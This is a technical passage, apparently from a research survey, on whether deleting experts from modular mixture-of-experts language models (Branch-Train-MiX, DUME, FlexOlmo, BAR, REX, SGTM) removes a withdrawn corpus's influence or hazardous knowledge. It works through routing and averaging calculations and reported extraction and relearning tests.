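Deleting an expert from a Branch-Train-MiX model does not remove all influence of that expert's training data, for two reasons. The first is that the merge averages the experts' attention and embedding parameters, and the finished model uses that average for every token. The code expert's parameters make up a quarter of the average, and deleting its feedforward networks leaves the average unchanged.

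Joint fine-tuning does more damage. For one token, the update to expert $j$ follows the gradient

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j} = g_j(x)\left(\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{FFN}_j(x)}{\partial \theta_j}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}$$

where $L$ is the prediction error, $\theta_j$ is the expert's parameters, $g_j(x)$ is its routing weight and $y$ is the layer's output. Experts that the router doesn't select have a weight of zero and get no update from that token. But the router always selects two experts, and only one of the four is the code expert. At every layer, each of the 32 billion code tokens therefore helps to update at least one expert from another domain. In the earlier example, the code expert had a weight of 0.73 and the maths expert had 0.27, so that line of code would train the maths expert as well.

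The router and attention also learn from all this code. If joint fine-tuning mainly trains the shared parameters, as Sukhbaatar and colleagues suggest, much of what the model learns from code at this stage is stored in parameters that remain after the expert is deleted. Some of it will be about how to coordinate the experts rather than about programming, but the data claim covers that too.

Freezing the experts would keep the code expert's corpus out of the maths, Wikipedia and Llama-2 networks, except for any text that also appears in their own training data. The router and shared parameters would still need replacing.

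A developer who has kept the experts from before the merge can remove the code expert properly by returning to step 3, leaving that expert out, and repeating the joint fine-tuning without code data. Sukhbaatar and colleagues spent 926 GPU-days after the seed model, 23% of them on the joint stage, so repeating that stage would take at most about 213 GPU-days. This is much less compute than training all the experts again, but much more than deleting a file takes, and the developer would have to do it for every withdrawal.

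### Subtracting an expert from an average

The averaged parameters would be easy to correct if nothing had changed them after the merge. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* introduces a method, DUME, that meets this condition. It builds the same kind of model as Branch-Train-MiX, with separate feedforward experts and averaged attention, but calculates the router directly and omits the joint fine-tuning. The paper claims that simple averaging lets a developer remove an expert exactly, which would give "perfect machine unlearning".

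For an average over $D$ experts, removing expert $r$ gives

$$\bar{\theta}_{\text{new}} = \frac{D\,\bar{\theta}_{\text{old}} - \theta_r}{D-1}$$

(The published formula has the new average on both sides, but the calculation makes sense only with the old one on the right.)

Suppose one attention parameter has the values 1.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.0 in four experts, so the average is 1.1. To remove the first expert, we multiply 1.1 by four to get 4.4, subtract 1.4 to get 3.0, and divide by three to get 1.0, which is the average of the other three values. This removes everything the first expert contributed to the parameter, provided that the other three never depended on its corpus.

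Now suppose that joint fine-tuning has moved the average from 1.1 to 1.16. The same subtraction gives (4.64 − 1.4)/3, or 1.08. A model that had never included the first expert would have started joint fine-tuning at 1.0 and moved by some other amount, because it would have trained on different data. In general, if later training has shifted the average by $\delta$, the result is

$$\frac{D(\bar{\theta}_{\text{old}} + \delta) - \theta_r}{D-1} = \bar{\theta}_{\text{new}} + \frac{D}{D-1}\,\delta$$

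With four experts, the subtraction keeps the effect of the joint fine-tuning and makes it a third larger. The subtraction would therefore not work on the finished Branch-Train-MiX model, whose shared parameters were trained on 80 billion tokens after the averaging.

### DUME's router and the claim of perfect unlearning

DUME avoids that problem for attention, but its router needs a closer look. The method runs text with known domain labels through the merged model and records the vector that reaches each router. It then finds the router weights $W$ that best predict the domain labels from those vectors:

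$$W = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y$$

Each row of $X$ is the vector for one token. The matching row of $Y$ has a 1 in the column for that token's domain and 0 elsewhere. The term $\lambda I$, a small constant times the identity matrix, keeps the calculation stable. Because $X^{\top}X$ and $X^{\top}Y$ are sums over tokens, each domain contributes a separate amount to them. A developer can store these amounts, subtract the withdrawn domain's share and recalculate $W$.

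That isn't quite enough for exact removal, because the vectors in $X$ were computed with averaged attention weights that included the withdrawn expert's. If the developer subtracts the law domain's amounts, for example, the amounts for maths and biology still depend on the law expert's attention weights. To get the router that would have existed without the law corpus, the developer has to average the attention weights again without the law expert, then run the remaining domains' text through the corrected model.

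The paper allows for recomputing the router's statistics when needed, so the claim of perfect unlearning can hold, but a developer who only subtracted the stored amounts would not achieve it. Recomputing the statistics takes little compute because it needs no training. In one test with three-billion-parameter models, 20 examples per domain gave an average score of 95.0, compared with 95.7 for 820 examples.

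DUME+, a further variant of DUME, trains the router on all domains after the merge. With the largest models tested (nine billion parameters), this raised average performance from 104.0% to 109.8% of what the separate experts achieved on their own domains. After that training, subtraction can no longer remove a domain exactly from the router, so the developer would have to repeat the router training without the withdrawn domain.

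The published removal experiments removed experts one at a time and measured perplexity. They show that the system still works with fewer experts, but they don't test relearning. The seed model may also have its own knowledge of the domain, which would remain after any expert was removed. In the reasoning tests, the experts started as Llama-3 or Gemma-2 models, which could already do some maths and programming.

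### How much domain knowledge attention holds

DUME's experiments also bear on the assumption behind averaging attention. They compared the trained parameters of different domain experts using a similarity score from 0 to 1. Attention parameters were only slightly more alike across domains than feedforward parameters. Attention scored 0.16 and feedforward 0.12 in the one-billion-parameter models, and 0.018 and 0.012 in the three-billion-parameter models.

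Differences between parameters don't have to mean differences in knowledge, but the perplexity results support the same conclusion. The one-billion-parameter system had experts for maths, biology, law and dialogue. When the researchers used domain labels to send every token to the correct expert, the system differed from the original expert only in its averaged attention, embeddings and other shared parts. Perplexity on legal text was still about 16% higher than the law expert's. The increase was about 7% for maths and 2–3% for biology and dialogue. So the law expert had stored a fair part of what it learned outside its feedforward networks, and averaging weakened that part without removing it.

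A simple alternative is to train only the feedforward networks in each expert and freeze everything else. The shared parameters then stay identical to the seed model's, so they don't need averaging. DUME sends labelled text straight to the matching expert at every layer, so each domain's router statistics depend only on the seed and that domain's expert. Subtracting a domain's stored statistics therefore gives exactly the router that the remaining domains would produce, and the data claim holds for that domain's corpus if the seed never trained on it.

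In the one-billion-parameter tests, freezing attention did not clearly reduce performance. DUME reached 92.6% of the fully trained experts' performance with frozen attention and 92.7% without freezing, and the frozen result varied by about three points between runs. FlexOlmo likewise trains its experts around frozen shared parameters and avoids joint training on the contributors' data.

### The missing deletion test

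Gururangan and colleagues tested DEMix by switching off each expert and comparing the result with a model retrained without that expert's domain. Sukhbaatar and colleagues report no such test for Branch-Train-MiX in the main experiments or the appendices, and no one seems to have published one for any model jointly fine-tuned after this kind of merge. A removal share therefore cannot be calculated.

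The omission is understandable, because the method was meant to improve performance and "Branch-Train-MiX" makes no claim about removal. A test would take fairly little compute, since the trained-without baseline would reuse the existing maths and Wikipedia experts and need only a new round of joint fine-tuning without code. It would be worth measuring maths as well as code after the deletion, because the routing results suggest that deleting the code expert could remove both too little knowledge of code and too much ability in maths.

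Later work has mostly treated the loss of modularity as a reason to change the design. *MixtureKit* (2025) notes that a Branch-Train-MiX model is less flexible than a system whose experts stay intact. *BTS* (Zhang, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism and proposes replacing the method with Branch-Train-Stitch, which freezes the seed model and all the experts and trains small "stitch" layers that pass information between them.

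Zhang and colleagues compared Branch-Train-Stitch with Branch-Train-MiX, using a seed model of 2.7 billion parameters and experts for code, maths and multilingual text. Branch-Train-Stitch averaged 28.1 on their tests, and the stronger of two Branch-Train-MiX versions averaged 27.4. Branch-Train-Stitch trained only 264 million parameters after the merge, compared with 7.2 billion for Branch-Train-MiX, but it had more parameters active for every token, at 11 billion.

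After removing an expert, a developer would retrain only the stitch layers. This solves the problem that joint fine-tuning creates for the data claim, but it does not address overlap between the expert's training data and the seed model's. The code expert in these experiments trained on code from the seed model's training mixture, so the frozen seed would keep what it had learned from that code after the expert was removed.

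Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) use an intermediate design called BAR in *Train Separately, Merge Together*. It adds experts for maths, code, tool use and safety to a seven-billion-parameter chat model. Each expert trains separately, and its attention parameters may change during the final stage. BAR then averages the attention parameters that have diverged and trains only the router, using 5% of the instruction data from all the domains. Removing an expert would therefore require averaging the attention parameters again without it and briefly retraining the router.

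Morrison and colleagues added experts one at a time and measured the results. With only the maths expert added, the model scored 20.2 on programming, and adding the code expert raised this to 48.1. The score of 20.2 is the baseline for a deletion test on that system, since it comes from a model trained without the code expert. If a developer deleted the code expert and left the averaged attention and router unchanged, a score well above 20.2 would suggest that these shared parts had kept some of the expert's ability.

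## FlexOlmo (2025): experts trained apart around a frozen public model

Branch-Train-MiX leaves traces of a deleted corpus mainly because it averages the experts' attention parameters and then trains the merged model on text from every domain. FlexOlmo avoids both steps. It trains each expert beside a frozen copy of the same seed model, which Shi and colleagues call the public model, then combines the finished experts into one MoE model that needs no further training. Deleting an expert therefore gives exactly the model the developers would have built without that expert's corpus. Optional router tuning after the merge weakens this guarantee slightly.

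FlexOlmo makes withdrawal possible, and it is also meant for owners who can't hand over their text at all, such as hospitals and banks. Federated learning is the usual proposal for them. The data stay where they are, and the owners repeatedly send parameter updates to one shared model. This requires constant synchronisation and mixes every owner's contribution into the same parameters. With FlexOlmo, each owner trains an expert on its own machines, at any time, and shares only the finished weights.

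### Training an expert beside the public model

The procedure has five steps:

1. A developer trains the public model on text that anyone may use. In the main experiment, this model had seven billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens of general web text.
2. A data owner takes the public model and gives every block two feedforward networks, both copied from the original one. The first is the public expert, which stays frozen, and the other becomes the owner's expert.
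3. The owner trains its expert on its own corpus, along with one row of the router in each block. Attention, embeddings, the public expert and the public expert's router row don't change.
4. The owner sends back the trained feedforward networks and router rows.
5. The developer puts the public expert and all the owners' experts into one MoE model and stacks their rows to form its router.

Shi and colleagues simulated the data owners with seven datasets: creative writing (202 billion tokens), news (158 billion), educational text (102 billion), code (83 billion), academic papers (59 billion), maths (20 billion) and Reddit (10 billion). Each expert trained on 50 billion tokens, so the maths and Reddit datasets were used more than once.

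The finished model has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion of them on each token, because four of its eight experts are active at a time. Each expert therefore has about 4.25 billion parameters and the shared part about 3 billion. Deleting one expert removes about 11% of the model's parameters.

The frozen public expert keeps the other experts compatible. When owners train separate copies of a seed model, the copies diverge and become hard to combine. In FlexOlmo, each owner trains an expert inside a model that also contains the public expert, so the new expert adapts to working alongside it. Because every owner's expert adapts to the same public expert and the same attention parameters, the owners' experts are likely to work together too.

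### One router row for each owner

An ordinary router trains on text from all the domains at once, which owners who can't share their data are unable to do. FlexOlmo splits the router's matrix into rows that the owners can train separately:

$$r(x) = W_r\,x, \qquad W_r = \begin{bmatrix} r_{\text{pub}} \\ r_1 \\ \vdots \\ r_n \end{bmatrix}$$

Here $x$ is the vector that enters the layer, and expert $i$ gets the score $r_i \cdot x$, which is high when $x$ points in roughly the same direction as the expert's row $r_i$. As in other MoE models, the layer keeps only the highest scores and converts them into weights with the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum.

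Each owner runs a sample of its documents (1,000 in the experiments) through a separate embedding model, GritLM-7B, which turns each document into a vector. The average of these vectors is the starting value of the owner's row. Training then adjusts the row together with the expert.

The weakness of this arrangement is that each row trains only against the public row. The maths row is trained to score higher than the public row on maths text, but the maths and news rows are not compared until the merge. Freezing the public row helps because it gives all the owners the same reference point for their scores.

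Shi and colleagues also add a negative number, the bias $b_i$, to each owner's score, so that an owner's expert outranks the public expert only if

$$r_i \cdot x + b_i > r_{\text{pub}} \cdot x$$

Suppose a token scores 2.3 for the maths expert and 2.0 for the public expert. The maths expert ranks first without a bias, but a bias of −0.5 lowers its score to 1.8 and puts the public expert first. To rank first, the maths row now has to match its own domain more closely, which should make the merged model less likely to route other owners' text to the maths expert.

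The researchers tested versions of a smaller model with four experts (public, maths, code and educational text) to see how much each of these choices contributes. The averages cover eight groups of tests.

| Version | Maths | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 8.1 | 1.0 | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo, router not tuned | 51.5 | 18.2 | 46.7 |
| Without the bias | 50.0 | 17.6 | 45.8 |
| Without the bias or the document embeddings | 44.9 | 16.6 | 44.4 |
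| Without training beside the public expert | 19.3 | 10.3 | 38.8 |
| FlexOlmo, router tuned | 50.7 | 17.3 | 47.8 |
| Ordinary MoE, same data, twice the compute | 53.4 | 27.0 | 51.5 |

Training beside the public expert clearly matters most. Without it, the merged model loses most of its maths ability and averages only about two points better than the public model. The bias accounts for less than a point, which may well be noise. These tests used 100 questions per subtask, and Shi and colleagues did not repeat the training runs because they considered it too expensive.

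Keeping the data apart lowered FlexOlmo's score by 3.7 points compared with an ordinary MoE model trained jointly on all the data (last row), mostly because the joint model was better at code and reasoning. With the same compute as FlexOlmo, and therefore half the data, the joint model scored 46.3, slightly less than FlexOlmo. A Branch-Train-MiX baseline scored 40.0, but its joint training could use only public text, so this was not a fair test of that method.

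### Deleting the news expert

Suppose a merged model has a public expert, a news expert and a maths expert, and uses the best two for each token. For a token in a newspaper article, the scores are 3.0 for news, 2.0 for public and 0.5 for maths. The two selected experts get these weights:

$$\text{news: } \frac{e^{3.0}}{e^{3.0}+e^{2.0}} = 0.73 \qquad \text{public: } \frac{e^{2.0}}{e^{3.0}+e^{2.0}} = 0.27$$

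Now the newspaper's owner withdraws its articles. The developer deletes the news expert's feedforward networks and its router rows. The scores of the other experts stay at 2.0 and 0.5 because each depends only on the expert's own row and the incoming vector. (In later blocks the vector itself will differ, since it no longer contains anything from the news expert.) The maths expert moves into the top two:

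$$\text{public: } \frac{e^{2.0}}{e^{2.0}+e^{0.5}} = 0.82 \qquad \text{maths: } \frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{2.0}+e^{0.5}} = 0.18$$

These are the weights the model would have used if the newspaper had never taken part. The attention, embeddings, public expert and public row come from the public model, which trained only on public text. The maths expert and its row come from a run that used the public model and the maths corpus. That run did not involve the news expert, so the maths owner would have produced the same weights without it.

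The data claim therefore holds, as long as the public model never trained on the withdrawn corpus and nobody trained the merged model afterwards. As with SILO's datastore, the removal share is 1 by construction. The order in which owners joined doesn't matter either, because every FlexOlmo expert starts from the public model. In the 64-domain version of Branch-Train-Merge, later experts inherited from earlier ones.

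Because deletion needs no training, a developer can also do it temporarily, for users who don't have permission to read an expert's corpus.

Deleting part of a corpus is harder. To withdraw one article, the news owner has to retrain its expert from the public model without that article, which in the main experiment would mean training on another 50 billion tokens. The other owners don't have to do anything. But someone whose text is in the public corpus can't have it removed this way, because every expert depends on the public model.

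### Overlap with the public text

Shi and colleagues designed their datasets to be disjoint, but they are less cleanly separated than data from real owners would be. The news, creative writing and public text all came from the same web collection, and a classifier labelled each document to separate them. It must have mislabelled some articles, and a story that several websites copied could appear in more than one dataset.

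The maths corpus is a more doubtful case because it includes web pages about maths, and the public text is a general web crawl from which FlexOlmo describes removing only news and creative writing. FlexOlmo treats the public model as never having trained on the maths data, but some of the same pages were probably in both. Deleting the maths expert would leave whatever the public model had learned from those pages.

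With a stronger public model, more ability would also remain after an expert is removed. An additional experiment started from a model trained on four trillion tokens. Before any experts were added, it scored 17.4 on maths and 8.7 on code, compared with 8.2 and 1.1 for the public model in the main experiment. Adding maths and code experts raised the scores to 51.0 and 18.9. If the owner of the maths corpus withdrew it from that system, the data claim would still hold, but the remaining model would be better at maths than the one in the main experiment.

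### Tuning the router on public text

Since the owners' rows never train against one another, the merged router isn't ideal. FlexOlmo has an optional remedy that still avoids sharing any closed document:

1. Each owner trains a small classifier to tell its own documents from public ones. In the experiments, the classifier had 22 million parameters and learned from 250,000 documents of each kind.
2. The owner uses the classifier to find the public documents that most resemble its own. This proxy set contains far less than 1% as much text as the closed corpus.
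3. After the merge, the developer tunes all the router rows on the proxy sets and other public text. This took five billion tokens in the main experiment.

Tuning raised the average score of the eight-expert model from 51.3 to 52.4. It improved the scores on news and poems but lowered the maths score from 52.1 to 48.5.

The step also breaks the strict guarantee. If the news owner withdraws after tuning, the news corpus still influences the public and maths rows in two ways. The classifier that chose some of the tuning text was trained on that corpus. The news expert was also part of the model during tuning, so every adjustment to the other rows depended partly on its outputs. This second influence would remain even if the developer had tuned the router on a random sample of public text.

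The newspaper token can illustrate such a trace. Suppose that tuning with the news expert present moved the token's public score from 2.0 to 1.8 and its maths score from 0.5 to 0.6, because the router learned to rely on the news expert for this kind of text. After the news expert is deleted, the public expert's weight is 0.77. If tuning without the news owner would have given scores of 2.1 and 0.5, the public expert's weight would have been 0.83, and the trace is the difference of 0.06 between the two weights.

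In this example, the trace makes the model worse at news, because the router has learned to give the public expert less weight on news articles and the expert meant to handle them has been removed. A perplexity test might then show a removal share above 1, even though the remaining parameters still depend on the withdrawn corpus.

The trace is probably small. The eight-expert router has one row of 4,096 numbers per expert in each of 32 blocks, or about a million parameters. Deleting an expert leaves about 918,000 of them, in a model of roughly 33 billion. They control only how the model weights its experts, so they could hardly store the text of an article. But Shi and colleagues don't report measuring the trace, and strictly, only the untuned router meets their stated requirement that removing a module guarantees complete removal of its data.

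A developer could easily restore the guarantee by saving the untuned router rows and going back to them after a withdrawal, though this would lower average performance by about a point. The developer could also repeat the tuning from those rows without the news expert and its proxy set. Comparing the resulting router with the one left by simple deletion would also measure the trace.

### Routing by domain

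Training experts on separate corpora doesn't guarantee that the router sends each expert the matching text. Shi and colleagues therefore recorded which experts were active on text from different domains. The matching expert was usually active. Maths text, for example, tended to activate the maths expert. The public expert was also active much of the time, as one would expect, since the other experts were trained alongside it. The combination of active experts varied from layer to layer.

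Most text therefore passes through several experts rather than one. On MMLU, performance improved until four experts were active and then levelled off. With four active, even a token that clearly belongs to the news domain also passes through three other experts, which can still process it if the news expert is removed.

Training on separate corpora strongly affected what each model could do on its own. The model trained only on maths scored 53.1 on maths and 42.6 on news writing, while the one trained only on news scored 2.5 on maths and 77.7 on news writing. The separation was incomplete, since the maths model also scored 15.8 on programming.

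### The news opt-out test

To demonstrate opt-out, Shi and colleagues removed the news expert and repeated their tests. The news-writing score fell and the scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed. This was expected, but news writing was a poor test because the public model was already good at it. The table compares news writing with the other specialised tasks.

| Task | Public model | Model trained on the matching data | FlexOlmo, not tuned | FlexOlmo, tuned |
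|---|---|---|---|---|
| News writing | 76.0 | 77.7 | 78.2 | 80.7 |
| Poem writing | 47.8 | 67.5 | 60.1 | 62.2 |
| Maths | 8.2 | 53.1 | 52.1 | 48.5 |
| Programming | 1.1 | 21.0 | 18.6 | 17.2 |
| Scientific literature | 48.1 | 52.0 | 54.4 | 54.3 |

On news writing, the full model scores only 4.7 points higher than the public model. Even if deletion lowered the score to the public model's, the full model would keep 94% of its original score. With the untuned router, for which the guarantee is exact, the gap is 2.2 points, so more than half of the 4.7-point improvement comes from tuning rather than from adding the experts.

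The gap is so small because of how the test works. The model gets the first 32 tokens of a short news article and continues it. Another language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, awards up to two points for journalistic quality, two for staying on topic and one for clarity, and the total is rescaled to 0–100. A gap of 4.7 points on that scale is less than a quarter of a point on the judge's five-point scale.

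Those criteria don't include whether the article is true. A model that has never trained on a newspaper's reports about a council election can invent a winner and a plausible quotation from the mayor, and still get a high score. The test measures whether the model can write in the style of a news report, which it could have learned from ordinary web pages. An owner who withdraws a news archive is more likely to care about the facts and wording in it.

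Removing the maths expert would have been a much better test, because the public model scores 8.2 on maths and the full model 48.5. Scores could also fall further on programming and poem writing. A good test of news knowledge would use questions about events that only the news corpus reported, or measure perplexity on articles from that corpus.

The published scores include something close to a second deletion test. Shi and colleagues built the eight-expert model by adding news, creative writing, academic and Reddit experts to the four-expert model. With an untuned router, deleting those four experts would restore the four-expert model, so comparing the two models' scores shows how a large deletion affects other abilities. Maths falls from 52.1 with eight experts to 51.5 with four, and programming from 18.6 to 18.2, so neither seems to depend on the deleted experts.

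The effect on general tests is more mixed. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, falls from 34.0 to 28.4, while the average on five question-answering tests rises from 53.2 to 58.6. Some of this is sampling error, because the smaller model was tested on 100 questions per subtask and the larger one on 1,000. But the public model's scores on the two versions of the tests differed by about a point at most, so sampling error probably doesn't explain changes of more than five points. Experts for one kind of text can apparently help or harm performance on another.

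Stable scores on unrelated tasks are also weaker evidence of domain separation than they seem, because an MoE model can sometimes lose experts with little harm even when it has no separate domains. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reports experiments that removed the highest-weighted active experts from a single layer of OLMoE, an ordinary MoE model with no domain experts. In the layers tested between the first and the tenth, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the average loss by less than 0.083, a rise of under 9% in perplexity. In the last layer, removing seven raised perplexity by about 54%. These numbers aren't directly comparable to FlexOlmo's, because deleting a FlexOlmo expert affects every layer at once.

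The overall gain from the experts is also smaller than the headline figure suggests. Shi and colleagues report an average improvement of 41% over the public model, but in their main results the average score rises from 42.4 to 52.4, a relative increase of 24%. This is still a larger gain than that of Branch-Train-Merge, which averaged 47.6 with two models active.

### Extracting training text from the weights

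An owner who shares an expert may worry that someone could recover the original documents from it. Shi and colleagues tested this on the maths expert, in the following way:

1. Take 10,000 documents from the maths corpus and give the model the first 32 tokens of each.
2. Let the model write a continuation of 256 tokens, ten times per document.
3. Count the document as extracted if any continuation is at least 90% similar to the original, judged by how many edits it takes to turn one into the other.

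The public model reproduced 0.1% of the documents, a separate model trained on the maths corpus reproduced 1.6%, and FlexOlmo with the maths expert included reproduced 0.7%. As a check on the method, a model overtrained on the same text a hundred times reproduced 60%.

The public model's 0.1%, or about ten documents, can be explained without a leak. Shi and colleagues looked at the examples and found that their openings largely determine what follows. Liu and colleagues found that models could complete similar sequences without having trained on them. The merged model has a lower rate than the maths model, probably because the other experts contribute to every token and dilute what the maths expert has memorised.

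A useful test of withdrawal would measure the rate after deleting the maths expert. The rate should fall to about 0.1%, unless the code, academic or educational experts trained on some of the same documents. This test would require no training, only another run of the same prompts, but the published test covers only the model with the maths expert included.

The FlexOlmo paper describes these extraction rates as a likely upper bound for its datasets, because the maths dataset was the smallest and its expert made three passes over it. But the paper lists the Reddit dataset at half that size. At 50 billion tokens per expert, the Reddit expert would have made about five passes over its data, so its extraction rate could be higher. A more determined attacker could also use longer openings or more attempts. The results support the conclusion that this attack recovers few documents, but not that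 the weights contain few.

For private or sensitive text, Shi and colleagues recommend differentially private training, which adds noise to the updates and mathematically limits how much any single document can affect the weights. Each owner can decide separately whether to use it. They did not test how much it would reduce an expert's performance.

Extraction also matters because deletion works only on copies that the developer controls. Anyone can download the FlexOlmo weights. If an owner withdrew a corpus from a model released this way, the developer could publish a new version without the expert trained on it, but people with the old version could keep using it and trying to extract text from it.

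### Later systems built on FlexOlmo

Clean deletion in FlexOlmo depends on freezing the shared parameters, but later work found a case where freezing them doesn't work. BAR (Morrison and colleagues) adds experts to a model that has already had post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. One of its experts learns to call external tools, which requires new special tokens. This expert scored 46.4 on tool use when the embeddings and output layer were free to change, but 20.3 when they were frozen, barely more than the 19.6 of a model with no tool training.

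Freezing the shared parameters also hindered reinforcement learning, which trains the model on problems whose answers a program can check. The maths expert made no visible progress until the shared parameters could change too. Morrison and colleagues suspect that pre-training mainly adds knowledge, which feedforward networks can hold, whereas post-training changes behaviour that also depends on attention. BAR therefore still freezes the shared parameters while an expert trains on large amounts of domain text, but lets some or all of them change in the later stages, so it has to average them after the merge.

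Their experiments also show how experts can overlap when owners use some of the same training data. Removing the safety expert from BAR and redoing the merge would give the four-expert model they tested before adding that expert. That model scored 74.9 on safety, compared with 51.3 for the starting model and 94.0 for the full model, so more than half of the improvement would remain.

The likely source is general instruction data, which Morrison and colleagues mixed into every expert's training to preserve its other abilities. A maths expert trained on maths instructions alone scored 43.2 on safety, while one also trained on the general data scored 72.7. If several FlexOlmo owners added the same general text to their corpora, the model would likewise keep much of what it had learned from that text after one expert was deleted.

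Replacing an expert gave a cleaner result. Swapping BAR's newer code expert for an older one, with the other experts fixed, lowered the programming score from 49.9 to 33.4 and moved no other category by more than 1.9 points. This shows that the system can change one ability with little effect on the others, but it doesn't test how much of an expert's knowledge remains after the expert is deleted.

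*FlexMoRE* (2026) keeps FlexOlmo's router design and makes the experts smaller. An expert can be a low-rank adapter instead of a full set of feedforward networks. The adapter stores a correction to an existing network as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a full replacement needs about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-64 correction needs about 0.5 million. When the router selects a low-rank expert, the model runs the network the adapter is attached to and applies the correction.

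If the adapter is attached to the public model, deletion can be as clean as in FlexOlmo. But *FlexMoRE* also allows an adapter to build on another owner's expert or on another adapter, and the base of each adapter has to be recorded. Deleting a news expert would disable any local-news adapter attached to it. The adapter's owner would have to retrain it from a base that never used the withdrawn corpus, as with the inherited experts in Branch-Train-Merge.

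The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) presents FlexOlmo, *FlexMoRE* and BAR as parts of one effort to let separate groups build a model together. Given that aim, it is natural to measure the effects of adding and upgrading experts. *EMO*, whose groups of experts form without domain labels, has the related aim of making a small group of experts usable without the rest of the model.

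## REX (2026): moving knowledge out of an already trained model

FlexOlmo keeps its experts separate from the start of their training, whereas most existing models have every part trained on mixed data. REX ("relocating into removable experts") works on an MoE model that has already been trained in this usual way. It adds new experts, concentrates one domain's knowledge in them and then deletes them. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* tests REX on hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, so the aim is to satisfy the capability claim rather than to withdraw anyone's corpus.

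REX builds on three methods that control which parameters a given text can change. Experiments with those methods used small models trained from scratch, so it was practical to train comparison models without the domain's data. Training such comparison models would cost far too much for the models used with REX, so the earlier experiments are a useful guide to its results.

### Gradient routing

Training computes a gradient for every parameter, meaning how much a small change in that parameter would change the prediction error, and then adjusts all the parameters to reduce the error. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking some of these updates depending on the text. In its simplest form, the rule is

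$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\, m_i(z)\, \frac{\partial L(z)}{\partial \theta_i}$$

where $z$ is the text, $L$ is the error, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $m_i(z)$ is a mask. A mask of 1 lets the update through and a mask of 0 blocks it. The parameter still takes part in the prediction either way. (Cloud and colleagues actually masked gradients as they flowed back through the network's intermediate values, which blocks updates less completely.)

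They first tried this on a model with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories. The goal was to remove stories that mention forests or trees, a fifth of the data:

1. Add extra neurons to some of the model's layers.
2. Train on all the stories. For selected words in the forest stories, reduce or even reverse the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, so that mainly the new neurons learn from them.
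3. Delete the new neurons, then train briefly on the other stories to repair the damage.

The model trained on unlabelled forest stories in the ordinary way. When some labels were missing, gradient routing still removed more knowledge of forest stories than retraining without the labelled ones did, but it also made the model worse at other stories.

DEMix did badly in the same test. Cloud and colleagues gave it one expert for labelled forest stories and another for everything else. Whenever any forest stories were unlabelled, deleting the forest expert improved the model's predictions on forest stories. The other expert had trained on the unlabelled forest stories and on far more text overall, so it predicted forest stories better than the forest expert did.

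Cloud and colleagues attribute the difference to an effect they call absorption. Suppose a model gives the correct next word in a biology article a probability of 0.1, and training on labelled biology then trains the designated neurons to raise it to 0.9. Those neurons are also active on unlabelled biology articles. The error signal at the output is proportional to one minus the probability, so it has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1, and an unlabelled article changes the other parameters much less. In DEMix, the forest expert is inactive on unlabelled stories, so it can't reduce the error signal in this way.

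Cloud and colleagues also tested a model with 700 million parameters. They chose 20 tokens related to virology and routed their updates to 80 neurons in each of the first eight blocks. Deleting those neurons badly damaged the model's performance overall, including on general web text. The researchers repaired the model with a short round of general training, then trained it for 20 steps on two biology documents to see whether the knowledge returned. Afterward, the loss was still 0.182 above its original level on biology text and 0.032 above it on general text, which corresponds to perplexity increases of about 20% and 3%. Leaving the 20 tokens out of the calculation hardly changed the biology figure, so the effect extended beyond those tokens. But training on two documents is a very weak attempt at relearning, and the researchers did not compare the result with a model trained without the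 biology text.

### SGTM: reserved parameters and unlabelled text

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). It reserves a few attention heads and feedforward neurons in every block for the domain that developers may want to remove. The training rule depends on the label:

| Text | Parameters used for prediction | Parameters updated |
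|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the domain | All | Reserved only |
| Labelled as something else | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

To measure how much knowledge leaks from unlabelled text, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and then removed Spanish. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English text and 965,000 tokens of Spanish. In effect, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the remaining parameters. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though these are all tiny models.

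Gradient measurements are consistent with the absorption account. Unlabelled Spanish text produced much larger relative updates in the reserved parameters than in the others. However, the other parameters received updates of fairly similar size from both languages. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

The larger REX experiment removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, where biology articles make up 3.7% of the text. After deletion, the model was as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with only about 1% of the compute. Models trained on filtered data matched an ordinary model trained with 4–5% of the compute. General knowledge fell by as much as it would have if the model had been trained with about 5% less compute.

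Those results make the deletion look more effective than it was. Even before the reserved parameters were deleted, the model performed only as well on biology as an ordinary model 15% of the way through training, so most of the gap came from the model never learning biology well. A looser version, which let biology text update more of the shared parameters, fell from 70% before deletion to 12% after it. That version demonstrates removable knowledge better, even though its final score is worse.

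Shilov and colleagues then tested relearning by fine-tuning each model on a mix of biology and other articles until it performed as well on biology as an ordinary model. They included a model treated with RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which trains an already trained model to produce meaningless internal vectors on text from the unwanted domain.

| Model | Biology tokens needed to recover |
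|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Trained without biology articles | 85 million |
| SGTM after deletion | 92 million |
| Trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environment articles | 92 million |

SGTM's 92 million tokens amount to about two-thirds of the biology text in the training corpus, so the model had to relearn much of the subject. Part of this resistance could reflect SGTM's slightly weaker general performance. To check, Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with less-trained versions of the filtered models that were no better than SGTM on general topics. SGTM then took about as many steps to recover as the model trained without biology articles. But its biology performance improved faster at first, which suggests that deletion had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

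### GRAM: how much the shared parameters keep

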